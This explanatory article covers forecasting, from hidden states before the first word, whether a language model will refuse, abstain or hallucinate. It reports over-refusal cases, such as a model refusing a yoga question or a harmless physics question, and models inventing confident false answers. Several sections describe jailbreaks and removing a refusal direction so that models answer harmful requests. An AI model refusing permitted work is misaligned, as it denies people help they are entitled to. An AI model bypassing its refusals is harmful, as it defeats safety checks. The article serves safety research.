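# Predicting from internal states whether a language model will refuse or abstain before it answers

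## Refusing, abstaining and hallucinating: what is being predicted

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces a response one short piece at a time. The model usually attempts what the prompt asks, but sometimes it declines because the request looks harmful or because it has no sound basis for an answer. It processes the whole prompt before producing the first piece of the response, and the numbers it computes in doing so, called internal states, carry information about which kind of response will follow. Researchers use these states to predict a non-answer or to catch a false answer before anyone sees it. The usefulness of a prediction depends on exactly what is being predicted, which can be unclear because researchers use their terms loosely.

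### Kinds of non-answer

Declining covers every non-answer, whatever the reason. A *safety refusal* declines a request as harmful or disallowed, as when a model responds "I can't help with that" to someone asking how to make a nerve agent. An *abstention* declines because the model lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer, or because the question isn't clear enough. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a good response would ask for it.

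*Partial abstention* mixes abstaining with answering. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), gives the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Such mixtures are common enough to complicate counting abstentions. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) checked 64 abstaining responses by hand and found false information in 11. One model, asked about an invented train crash, correctly said it had no record of it but then described another incident that had not happened either.

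A *hallucination* is a fluent, confident answer that is false or unsupported; some authors prefer the word confabulation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The opposite error is *over-refusal*, declining a safe request, or *over-abstention*, declining a question that the model could have answered. A recent example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older model answered each question it refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Claude Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37% of the questions.

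Papers differ on whether rejecting a question's premise counts as abstaining. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for everything that is here called declining, including responses that reject the premise. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, count many such responses as failures. They asked models how many armor points copper horse armor gives in the game *Minecraft*, an item that the game's wiki documented only after the models' sources ended. Gemma 4 31B responded that its sources listed only other materials, which is an abstention. Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure of 8 (the answer is 4). Qwen3 32B asserted that no such item existed and that it would therefore give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this last response a *premise denial*. The model had no grounds for the claim, since an item missing from old documents may well exist today. Anyone who trains a forecaster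 on labelled responses adopts the rule used to label them, and the choice of rule can change results. When Thakur and colleagues relabelled premise denials as abstentions, only some of their findings held.

### Three reasons to decline

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for declining into three categories. The first is the query, which may be ambiguous or incomplete, or may ask for something nobody could know. The second is the model's knowledge, because the model may be likely to get a question wrong even when there is nothing wrong with the question. The third is human values, which covers requests that endanger safety, privacy or fairness, and requests for the model's personal opinions.

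In the formal version of the scheme, for a prompt *x* and a candidate response *y*, a system designer supplies an answerability score *a(x)*, a confidence score *c(x, y)*, and value scores *h(x)* and *h(x, y)*, each between 0 and 1. The system declines outright if any score is 0, answers if all are 1, and partially abstains otherwise. The designer decides how to combine the scores.

Answerability and the harmfulness of a request depend only on the prompt *x*, so in principle they are fixed before the model answers. Confidence depends on the answer *y*, so a forecast of correctness made before the model answers has to estimate how good that answer will be.

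The query and the model's knowledge are also easy to confuse as reasons for not answering, because most benchmarks label questions. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that these labels are the same for every model, but the reason a particular model cannot answer may lie in that model.

### What exists before the first word

Software first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, so the string DEEPSEEK becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and mixes in information from earlier positions. The vector that a layer produces at one token position is a *hidden state*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, so a question of 50 tokens yields 1,600 hidden states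 of 4,096 numbers each.

The model processes all the prompt tokens in a single pass. Each token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last prompt token's state can depend on the whole prompt. In a chat model, this token is usually part of the formatting that opens the model's turn, not the user's question. The model uses the top-layer state at this position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks the first output token. That token is added to the input, and the process repeats until the response is complete.

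Most methods predict the response from the hidden states at the last prompt token, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier that maps a hidden state to a label. The model has to compute these states anyway, so the prediction takes little extra compute. Because sampling involves chance, the same hidden states can lead to an abstention on one run and a guess on the next. Even a perfect forecast would therefore often be a probability rather than a yes or no.

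### Four prediction targets

Papers that claim to predict when a model "knows what it doesn't know" may be predicting any of four things:

- **Whether the model will decline.** This is a fact about behaviour, and researchers obtain the label by running the model.
- **Whether it should decline.** This is a judgement. It depends on the prompt, on what the model can do, and on how much worse a wrong answer is than none.
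- **Whether its answer would be right.** If the model declines, researchers can obtain this label only by making it answer.
- **Whether the prompt is harmful or unanswerable.** This belongs to the prompt and is the same for every model.

The question "In which city does Maren Holloway's novel *The Tin Orchardist* take place?" is harmless but unanswerable if neither the author nor the book exists. Every model should decline to answer it, but models differ in whether they do. Jung and Gonen asked models similar place questions about invented events, works and locations. Gemma 3 12B supplied details 85% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash 28%, and Llama 3.1 8B 4%. For the same prompt, a system that predicts Gemma's behaviour can therefore be correct to output "will answer" while a system that detects unanswerable questions is correct to output "unanswerable".

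Small changes to the example move the labels independently:

| | Invented novel, model names a city | Invented novel, model reports no record of it | Real but obscure novel, model names the wrong city | Famous novel, model declines anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it decline? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should it decline? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would its answer be right? | No | No | No | Yes |
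| Is the prompt harmful or unanswerable? | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Neither | Neither |

The question about the obscure novel has an answer, so a detector of unanswerable questions should not flag it, even though this model will get it wrong.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured this gap. For each of five models, Wagner sorted questions into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. Wagner ranked the same questions by two scores. One was the model's confidence in its output, computed from the probabilities of the tokens it produced. The other came from a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token, trained to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. For Gemma 2 2B, the average scores in standardised units were as follows.

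| Score | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Output confidence separates correct answers from the rest but hardly distinguishes wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The probe separates out the unanswerable questions but gives right and wrong answers nearly the same score. Wagner found much the same pattern in the four other models. Some of the probe's success may come from the wording of the questions, since the unanswerable ones in this benchmark also read differently. A classifier that saw only the text of each question, without using a language model, ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 87% of the time, compared with 97 to 99% for the hidden states. Whether or not the probe relies on wording, it does not detect whether the answer will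 be right.

### How often models fail to abstain

If models declined whenever they should, the first two targets would coincide and a forecast of behaviour would be enough. They do not. The usual reference point is AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues began with 82 candidate datasets and ended with 20, which hold more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These fall into six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer;
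- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer has changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the context lacks a needed detail;
- the user's intent is unclear.

For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took existing exam problems and deleted everything before the final question, which removed information needed to solve them. A second language model judged whether each response abstained. This judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

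Across 20 models, the share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all in one dataset to nearly none in another, a set of medical questions with missing details. Size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both sorts of model.

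Those models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are now old, and newer tests give mixed results. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on 300 unanswerable questions about *Minecraft* features that appeared after March 2025, and on 700 answerable ones. Without search, the models abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. When a search step supplied five related passages from the older wiki, the figure rose to 56.4%. Letting the models request further searches lowered it to 46.4% and barely improved accuracy on the answerable questions. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstention. The test covers only one game, and the instructions didn't mention that the game might contain items newer than the models' training data, so the low abstention rates may partly reflect an unstated assumption about dates.

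PhantomBench tests invention more directly, using 62,411 made-up terms and names that do not occur in a corpus of more than three billion documents. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash whether an invented technical term existed, it wrongly accepted the term 6% of the time, but when they asked what the term meant, it supplied a meaning 42% of the time. The slightly older Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on the second question, at 37%. Models that rarely invented anything also tended to abstain more on real, common concepts, so general caution explains part of their low invention rates.

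On questions that do have documented answers, the best models have improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scores models from −100 to 100, rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and treating abstentions as neutral. When the first version was released in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on a version from which the firm has removed the easiest questions.

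The same test includes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but it still answers most of the questions it does not get right. On the test's earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. It answered 67.2% of questions correctly on that version, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 24 in every 100 questions.

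### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain this tendency in two steps. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. They prove that a model that fits its training text well must produce errors at roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, or more. Errors are hard to avoid on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, even when the text contains no errors.

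Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but the second step of the argument is that scoring discourages abstaining. Suppose a guess has probability *p* of being right. Under plain accuracy, the guess scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better however small *p* is. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the guess scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above 0 only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, guessing is better than abstaining only when *p* is above 75%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

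The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds measurements. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of 4,326 factual questions and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors. In a second experiment, the prompts given to four leading models of late 2025 included the scoring rule. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

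None of this proves that leaderboards caused any particular model's behaviour, and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% shows that developers can counteract their influence. But Kirichenko and colleagues do have evidence from within one training process. They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published it after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most scenarios while the model learned from example responses and human preferences, then fell in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct.

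## How a forecast is made from the state after the prompt

To forecast whether a model will decline a prompt, researchers first record how it responded to many other prompts. They pair each response with the model's hidden state for that prompt, then fit a simple formula that predicts the response from the state. Ashok and May (2025) did this for refusals, abstentions and several other behaviours in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, which is the running example here.

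### From prompts to labelled hidden states

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect prompts, some that the model will probably decline and some that it will probably answer.
2. Run each prompt through the model and store the hidden state at the last prompt token, from one layer or from all of them.
3. Let the model write its response.
4. Label the response, for example 1 if the model declined and 0 if it answered.
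5. Fit a probe that predicts the labels from the hidden states, using only some of the prompts.
6. Score the remaining prompts and compare the scores with what the model did.

After that, the probe can score a new prompt before the model has written anything.

To study declining, Ashok and May took prompts from three datasets. WildJailbreak has 262,000 prompt-response pairs. Its prompts include plainly harmful requests, harmless ones, and *jailbreaks*, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. SelfAware and KnownUnknown mix answerable and unanswerable questions. According to *Abstention geometry*, a post that applies the same procedure to SelfAware, the dataset's unanswerable questions include subjective, hypothetical and contradictory ones, and questions about the future.

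For WildJailbreak, Ashok and May instructed the model to comply unless the request was malicious. For the other two datasets, they told it to reason about the question, then answer only if the question was answerable. The probe therefore had to predict a decision that the model would state only after reasoning. They wrote a separate prompt for each dataset so that a program could reliably extract the decision from the output. These prompts made the labels cleaner, but they also explicitly told the model to abstain when appropriate. A chat assistant without such instructions may behave differently on the same questions, and a probe for it would need new labels.

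Randomness in sampling complicates the labelling. Researchers can remove it by having the model always pick the most probable token, or they can sample several responses per prompt and use the share that decline as the label.

### Fitting the probe

Logistic regression is the usual choice of probe. It turns a hidden state *h* into a probability of declining:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

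Here *w* holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If *w*·*h* + *b* is large and positive, *p* is close to 1; if it is large and negative, *p* is close to 0; if it is zero, *p* is 0.5. Software searches for the *w* and *b* that minimise the average of the following loss over the training prompts, where *y* is the label:

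−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to the label, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches the opposite label.

For Llama 3.1 8B, *w* has 4,096 weights, but the training set may have perhaps 1,000 prompts. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always separate those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore not evidence that the probe will work on new ones. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights to limit this memorising, and they judge the probe only on prompts it did not train on.

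The *difference-in-means* method needs no search. It averages the hidden states of the prompts that the model declined, averages those of the prompts that it answered, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction *w*. With *μ* as the midpoint between the two averages and ||*w*|| as the length of *w*, the score of a new hidden state is

*s*(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*)·*w* / ||*w*||

The score is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to *h*, measured along the line that joins them. A positive score means the prompt is on the declining side. Unlike the output of logistic regression, the score is not a probability.

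Logistic regression often separates the two groups better because it can learn to ignore numbers that vary widely within both. The difference in means doesn't account for that variation, but it is harder to overfit. Its direction is simply the average shift from prompts the model answers to prompts it declines, which makes it a natural choice for steering.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,096. The model declined three training prompts, with hidden states (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 3), and answered three others, with hidden states (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1). The direction *w* is then (4, 3), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (3, 2.5). For a hidden state (*h*₁, *h*₂), the formula simplifies to

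*s* = 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂ − 3.9

Eight new prompts get these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Score | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 4) | 3.3 | Declined |
| B | (5, 3) | 1.9 | Declined |
| C | (5, 2) | 1.3 | Answered |
| D | (4, 3) | 1.1 | Declined |
| E | (2, 3) | −0.5 | Declined |
| F | (3, 1) | −0.9 | Answered |
| G | (2, 1) | −1.7 | Answered |
| H | (1, 0) | −3.1 | Answered |

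If every positive score counts as a forecast that the model will decline, the forecasts are right for six of the eight prompts (75%) and wrong for C and E.

*AUROC* measures the ranking without needing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen declined prompt scores above a randomly chosen answered one. Four declined and four answered prompts make 16 pairs. The declined prompt scores higher in 14 of them, all except C with D and C with E, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

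A forecaster can also make no forecast when a score is close to zero. *Coverage* is the share of prompts for which it makes a forecast, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those prompts. If it makes a forecast only when the score is at least 1 or at most −1, it leaves out E and F. Coverage is then 75%, and five of the six forecasts are right, so selective accuracy is 83%. Raising the cut-off to 1.5 leaves only A, B, G and H. All four forecasts are right, but coverage falls to 50%. Selective accuracy therefore means little without the coverage.

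Accuracy also depends on how common each outcome is. SelfAware has 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, so a detector that labelled every question answerable would be right 69% of the time. *Abstention geometry* therefore uses *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on the two groups, so the same detector would score 50%.

AUROC does not have this problem, but it can be high even when alarms come too late or go off at random. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests alarms that monitor a model while it writes and should go off before the output goes wrong. One was a trivial rule that went off when a response reached the maximum length. On the open model Apertus, this rule separated failed responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.999, but it scored 0 for early warning because its alarms came some 3,300 tokens too late. A probe with an AUROC of 0.998 scored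 0.78 for early warning. Random alarms reached an AUROC of 0.89, presumably because failed responses were longer and gave the alarms more chances to go off. A forecast from the last prompt token is always early, so comparisons with methods that read the response should consider timing as well as AUROC.

### What Ashok and May found

In the first version of their paper, Ashok and May read layer 18 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. They let the probe commit only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they set with a statistical method that bounds its error rate. The probe was right more than 90% of the time when it committed, but how often it committed varied widely:

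| Dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 83% |
| SelfAware | 44% |
| KnownUnknown | about 15% |

Despite the similar accuracy, the probe is much less useful on KnownUnknown, where it would give a forecast for only about 150 out of 1,000 prompts. The model would have to process the other 850 as usual before anyone could see what it does. The datasets may partly explain the gap, since jailbreaks often have a recognisable style, while an unanswerable question can look just like an answerable one.

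The version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS describes a warning system that uses the probes' forecasts. The system reduced successful jailbreaks by 91%, from 30% of attempts to 2.7%. Its value also depends on how many safe requests it blocks, since a system that blocked every request would prevent every jailbreak.

The same method predicted behaviours unrelated to declining. For example, Ashok and May asked for answers in exactly three numbered points, or in a fixed data format, and trained probes to predict when the model would break the format. They also predicted the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens it produced, but for that test they kept only the most and least confident quarters of responses. Dropping the middle half makes the groups easier to tell apart, so the result is little evidence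 of how well the method works on borderline cases.

In another set of tests, the model had to classify a text, for instance as positive or negative, after writing out its reasoning. When the probe's confidence in the final label was high enough, the system used the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning. This reduced computation by 65% on average across 27 datasets, and accuracy fell by less than 1.4%.

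Ashok and May read the model's state at the final input token and compared layers. Early layers gave poor forecasts. Whether a middle or a late layer worked best depended on the task and the dataset, with no consistent pattern, so layer 18 is not a special place where models decide whether to decline. A researcher who tries all 32 layers should choose among them on a separate set of prompts, because the best of 32 results on the test set will look good partly by luck.

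The probes often needed fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, although the largest training sets had 50,000. Forecasts improved consistently with model size across Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The main results also held for a Mistral model and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

Longer outputs were harder to predict, which makes sense because each token the model writes can change what follows. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that reason in writing. Early in the reasoning, hidden states carried some information about the final answer to easier problems, but almost none for harder problems with several steps. On tasks that combine several operations, probes could reliably read the exact answer only one or two steps before the end.

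Probes failed most clearly on multiple-choice questions. Ashok and May reduced each question to two options and trained a probe to predict whether the model would choose the wrong one, but the probe did little better than chance. They suggest that a linear probe can find only what the hidden state already encodes clearly, and that a model often cannot recognise its own error without outside knowledge. The test was also hard because random guessing is right half the time, so many of the labels reflect luck. Probes do not fail on all questions, however. *No Answer Needed* found probes that predict, from the question alone, whether a model will answer trivia correctly.

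### Controls that a credible result needs

If a probe predicts the label well on new prompts, something in the hidden state correlates with the label, but it could be as simple as a word in the prompt. Researchers can rule out simpler explanations with five controls: a text-only baseline, shuffled labels, matched prompts, a check on the person or program that labels the responses, and a test on unseen datasets.

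A text-only baseline is a classifier that sees the prompt but none of the model's hidden states. If it predicts refusals as well as the probe does, the hidden states add nothing to the prediction, and the simpler classifier is enough. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several ways of predicting a label on seven tasks, including probes on hidden states, prompting a language model to judge the text, and TF-IDF, which only counts words and gives rare ones more weight. TF-IDF scored well above chance and was among the best methods when the test data differed from the training data. With only seven tasks, small differences between the methods could be due to chance, but the result is a good reason to report a word-counting score alongside a probe's accuracy. Wagner's comparison on unanswerable questions is informative because it gives both.

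*Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how a baseline can be designed to address a specific doubt. The experiment tested whether a model keeps track of events in a transcript as they unfold. A probe might succeed just by counting events of each kind, so the comparison focused on places in the transcript where those counts left the answer ambiguous. There, no method that ignored the order of events could exceed 60.4%. A classifier given only the words and their counts got 53%, while the probe got 80.8%, so the probe must have used information about the order.

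To test a probe, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the prompts at random, train a new probe on them, and check its accuracy on the test prompts. If the accuracy is above chance, information has leaked between the training and test sets, perhaps because near-identical prompts appear in both.

*Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on probing, describes a more demanding version, Hewitt and Liang's *control task*. It gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which words go with which label. If a probe does nearly as well on this task as on the real one, its real score may also come from memorising. *Whack a mole with a broken hammer* used random labels that depended only on a transcript's phrasing, and found that the high scores in early layers came partly from memorised templates.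 The same experiment ran the probe on an untrained model with random weights, where it scored much lower than on the trained one. This comparison is useful because even random weights pass on some information about the input, which a probe can use.

Matched prompts have nearly the same wording but different labels. For example, "How do I kill a person on my street?" should trigger a safety refusal, but "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" should not. A probe that has learned to react to "kill" will fail on such pairs. Without them, a probe may succeed for the wrong reason, for instance because all the harmful prompts come from one source and all the harmless ones from another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts performed poorly on data unlike their training data. They attribute this to the probes having learned superficial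 patterns in the prompts instead of their harmfulness.

The labels need checking too, because a program or a second language model usually decides which responses count as declining. If a judge is right 88% of the time, like the one in AbstentionBench, and its errors are random, even a perfect forecast of the model's behaviour will appear only 88% accurate. Systematic errors are worse because a probe can learn to predict them, which raises its measured accuracy. For example, the judge might always miss polite refusals that end with a helpful suggestion. A simple way to catch such errors is to have people label a random sample of responses, including ones where the probe and the judge disagree.

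Finally, a probe should be tested on datasets that played no part in its training. Test prompts from the same dataset tend to share its sources, phrasing and topics, so they cannot show whether the probe relies on any of these. Ashok and May found that their probes carried over to unseen datasets, whereas Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious input did not. The first study predicted what the model would do and the second predicted whether a prompt was malicious, so success at one task does not show that a probe would succeed at the other. A probe meant for real users needs testing on prompts like theirs.

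### What steering can show that a probe cannot

Even a probe that passes all five controls shows only a correlation. *Probes and Validity* lists several ways a model could carry information without using it. The information may be a side effect of another computation, appear too late to affect the output, or sit in a part of the hidden state that later layers never read. Suppose a hidden state encodes whether a prompt is in French. If the declined prompts in a dataset are exactly the French ones, a probe can use this information to predict declining perfectly, even though the language has no effect on what the model does.

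*Steering* tests for a causal effect by changing the hidden state and observing the response. The researcher picks a direction *w*, often a difference in means, and replaces the hidden state at some layer with

*h*′ = *h* + *αw*

The number *α* sets the size of the change to the state and whether the direction is added or subtracted. The model then continues its computation from the altered state. The direction affects whether the model declines if adding it makes the model decline prompts it used to answer and subtracting it makes the model answer prompts it used to decline.

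In the worked example, the model answered prompt F, whose hidden state was (3, 1). Adding *w* = (4, 3) once moves the state to (7, 4) and raises the score from −0.9 to 4.1. Adding *w* always raises the score by 5, the length of *w*, whatever the model does next, so the finding is whether the model now declines, not the higher score.

Researchers can also remove a direction altogether. With *u* = *w* / ||*w*||, which points the same way as *w* but has length 1, the altered state is

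*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

Removing the direction *w* deletes the hidden state's component along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged. This tests whether the model can still decline without that component, whereas adding the direction tests whether it is enough to cause declining. The two tests can give different results because a model might have two separate routes to a refusal, so that adding either direction triggers one but removing only one direction changes nothing.

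Steering experiments need their own controls because a strong push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and a judge may count the resulting nonsense as a failure to answer. Researchers compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length, and check that the steered model still writes fluently and handles unrelated tasks. Even a successful push does not prove that the model normally decides this way. In the example, the push moved prompt F to (7, 4), further along *w* than any training prompt, and a model may respond to such a state in ways that no real prompt would cause.

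Causal tests can also lead to better forecasts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether models would produce correct outputs on tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They first identified internal variables that play a causal role in how the model does the task. One of their methods checks whether the model has computed the key variables for a given input, and the other predicts correctness from the variables' values. Both methods had a high AUROC on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they outperformed methods whose features had no established causal role.

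## Forecasting safety refusals

Much of what researchers know about refusals inside a model builds on a 2024 steering experiment, which seemed to show that refusal has a single internal cause. Later experiments showed that the mechanism is more complicated, which matters for forecasting refusals.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded hidden states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at each formatting token after the user's request. The difference between the harmful and harmless means at each layer and token gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals while changing little else.

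Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B responded that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

The chosen layer was between a quarter and just over three-quarters of the way through each network. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might only encode particular opening words, such as "I". The signal therefore exists well before the model computes its first word, which is encouraging for forecasting.

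However, the experiment tested whether the direction could control refusal, not whether it could predict refusal. The models also refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so the direction might encode that a request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or both. To tell these apart, researchers need harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers.

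### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mismatched requests in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. Both states can depend on the entire request.

At each position, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the mismatched requests were closer to.

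| | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Hidden states tend to group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later. Moving a probe from the first position to the second may therefore make it predict refusals instead of detecting harmful requests.

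Each position also yields its own direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues reported in their conference slides that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so these refusals could not show that the directions have different effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

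The cake example proves little about the refusal direction, because the direction might simply favour the word "No". The test on a harmful request is more informative. The model first answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If that direction made the model rate requests as more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the paper, made the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so the direction had not produced a true refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work more shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal in a given context. A prompt's score along this direction may therefore partly predict the response's opening words.

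The distinction also helps to explain some jailbreaks, in which the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. On persuasion-based jailbreak prompts that the model Qwen2 had answered, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content. Because Qwen2 had not refused these prompts, Latent Guard's correct detections of harm would have been incorrect as forecasts of refusal.

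The gap between the harmfulness and refusal signals may not be permanent. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples their directions to make models more resistant to jailbreaks. If the method works as intended, detecting harm and forecasting refusal will become more similar tasks in models trained with it.

### Different kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues treated all harmful requests as one group. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request. Some were safety categories, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were incomplete, that needed an ability the model lacked, or that treated the model as human. One consisted of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

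Each category had at least 32 prompts that the model should decline and an equal number that it should answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66 degrees), though some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete requests and missing abilities.

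Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused. The style of the refusal varied by direction. One direction produced moral objections, another reminders that the model is not human, and another brief expressions of confusion.

The similar refusal rates are weaker evidence of a common mechanism than they may seem. At the strengths Joad and colleagues reported, most of the directions made the models refuse more than 90% of both harmful and harmless requests, which left little room for the directions to differ. Removing the safety direction revealed more of a difference, because the models still declined about 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories.

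Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features from a large set. They found a small core of features common to all the categories and many others active in only one or a few, including one for legal disclaimers and one for terse "I don't understand" replies.

The geometry of the refusal directions suggests a risk for forecasting, though Joad and colleagues did not set out to forecast refusals. With a cosine of 0.5 between two categories' directions, a shift along one produces a shift only half as large along the other. A probe trained only on refusals about hate speech might therefore give low scores to requests for medical advice that the model is about to refuse. Training on several categories should help, since the features they share would then be the most reliable signal.

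### A harmless question that sounds dangerous

A detector of harmful prompts can fail to predict refusals, because models sometimes refuse harmless prompts. For *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) gave ChatGPT questions from Quora. One person had sincerely asked how destructive a bomb would be if it contained all the uranium in the world. The question is about physics, and nobody could act on the answer. ChatGPT still refused, saying that it was not programmed to promote violence.

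A harm detector should label this question "harmless", while a forecaster of ChatGPT's behaviour should predict "will refuse".

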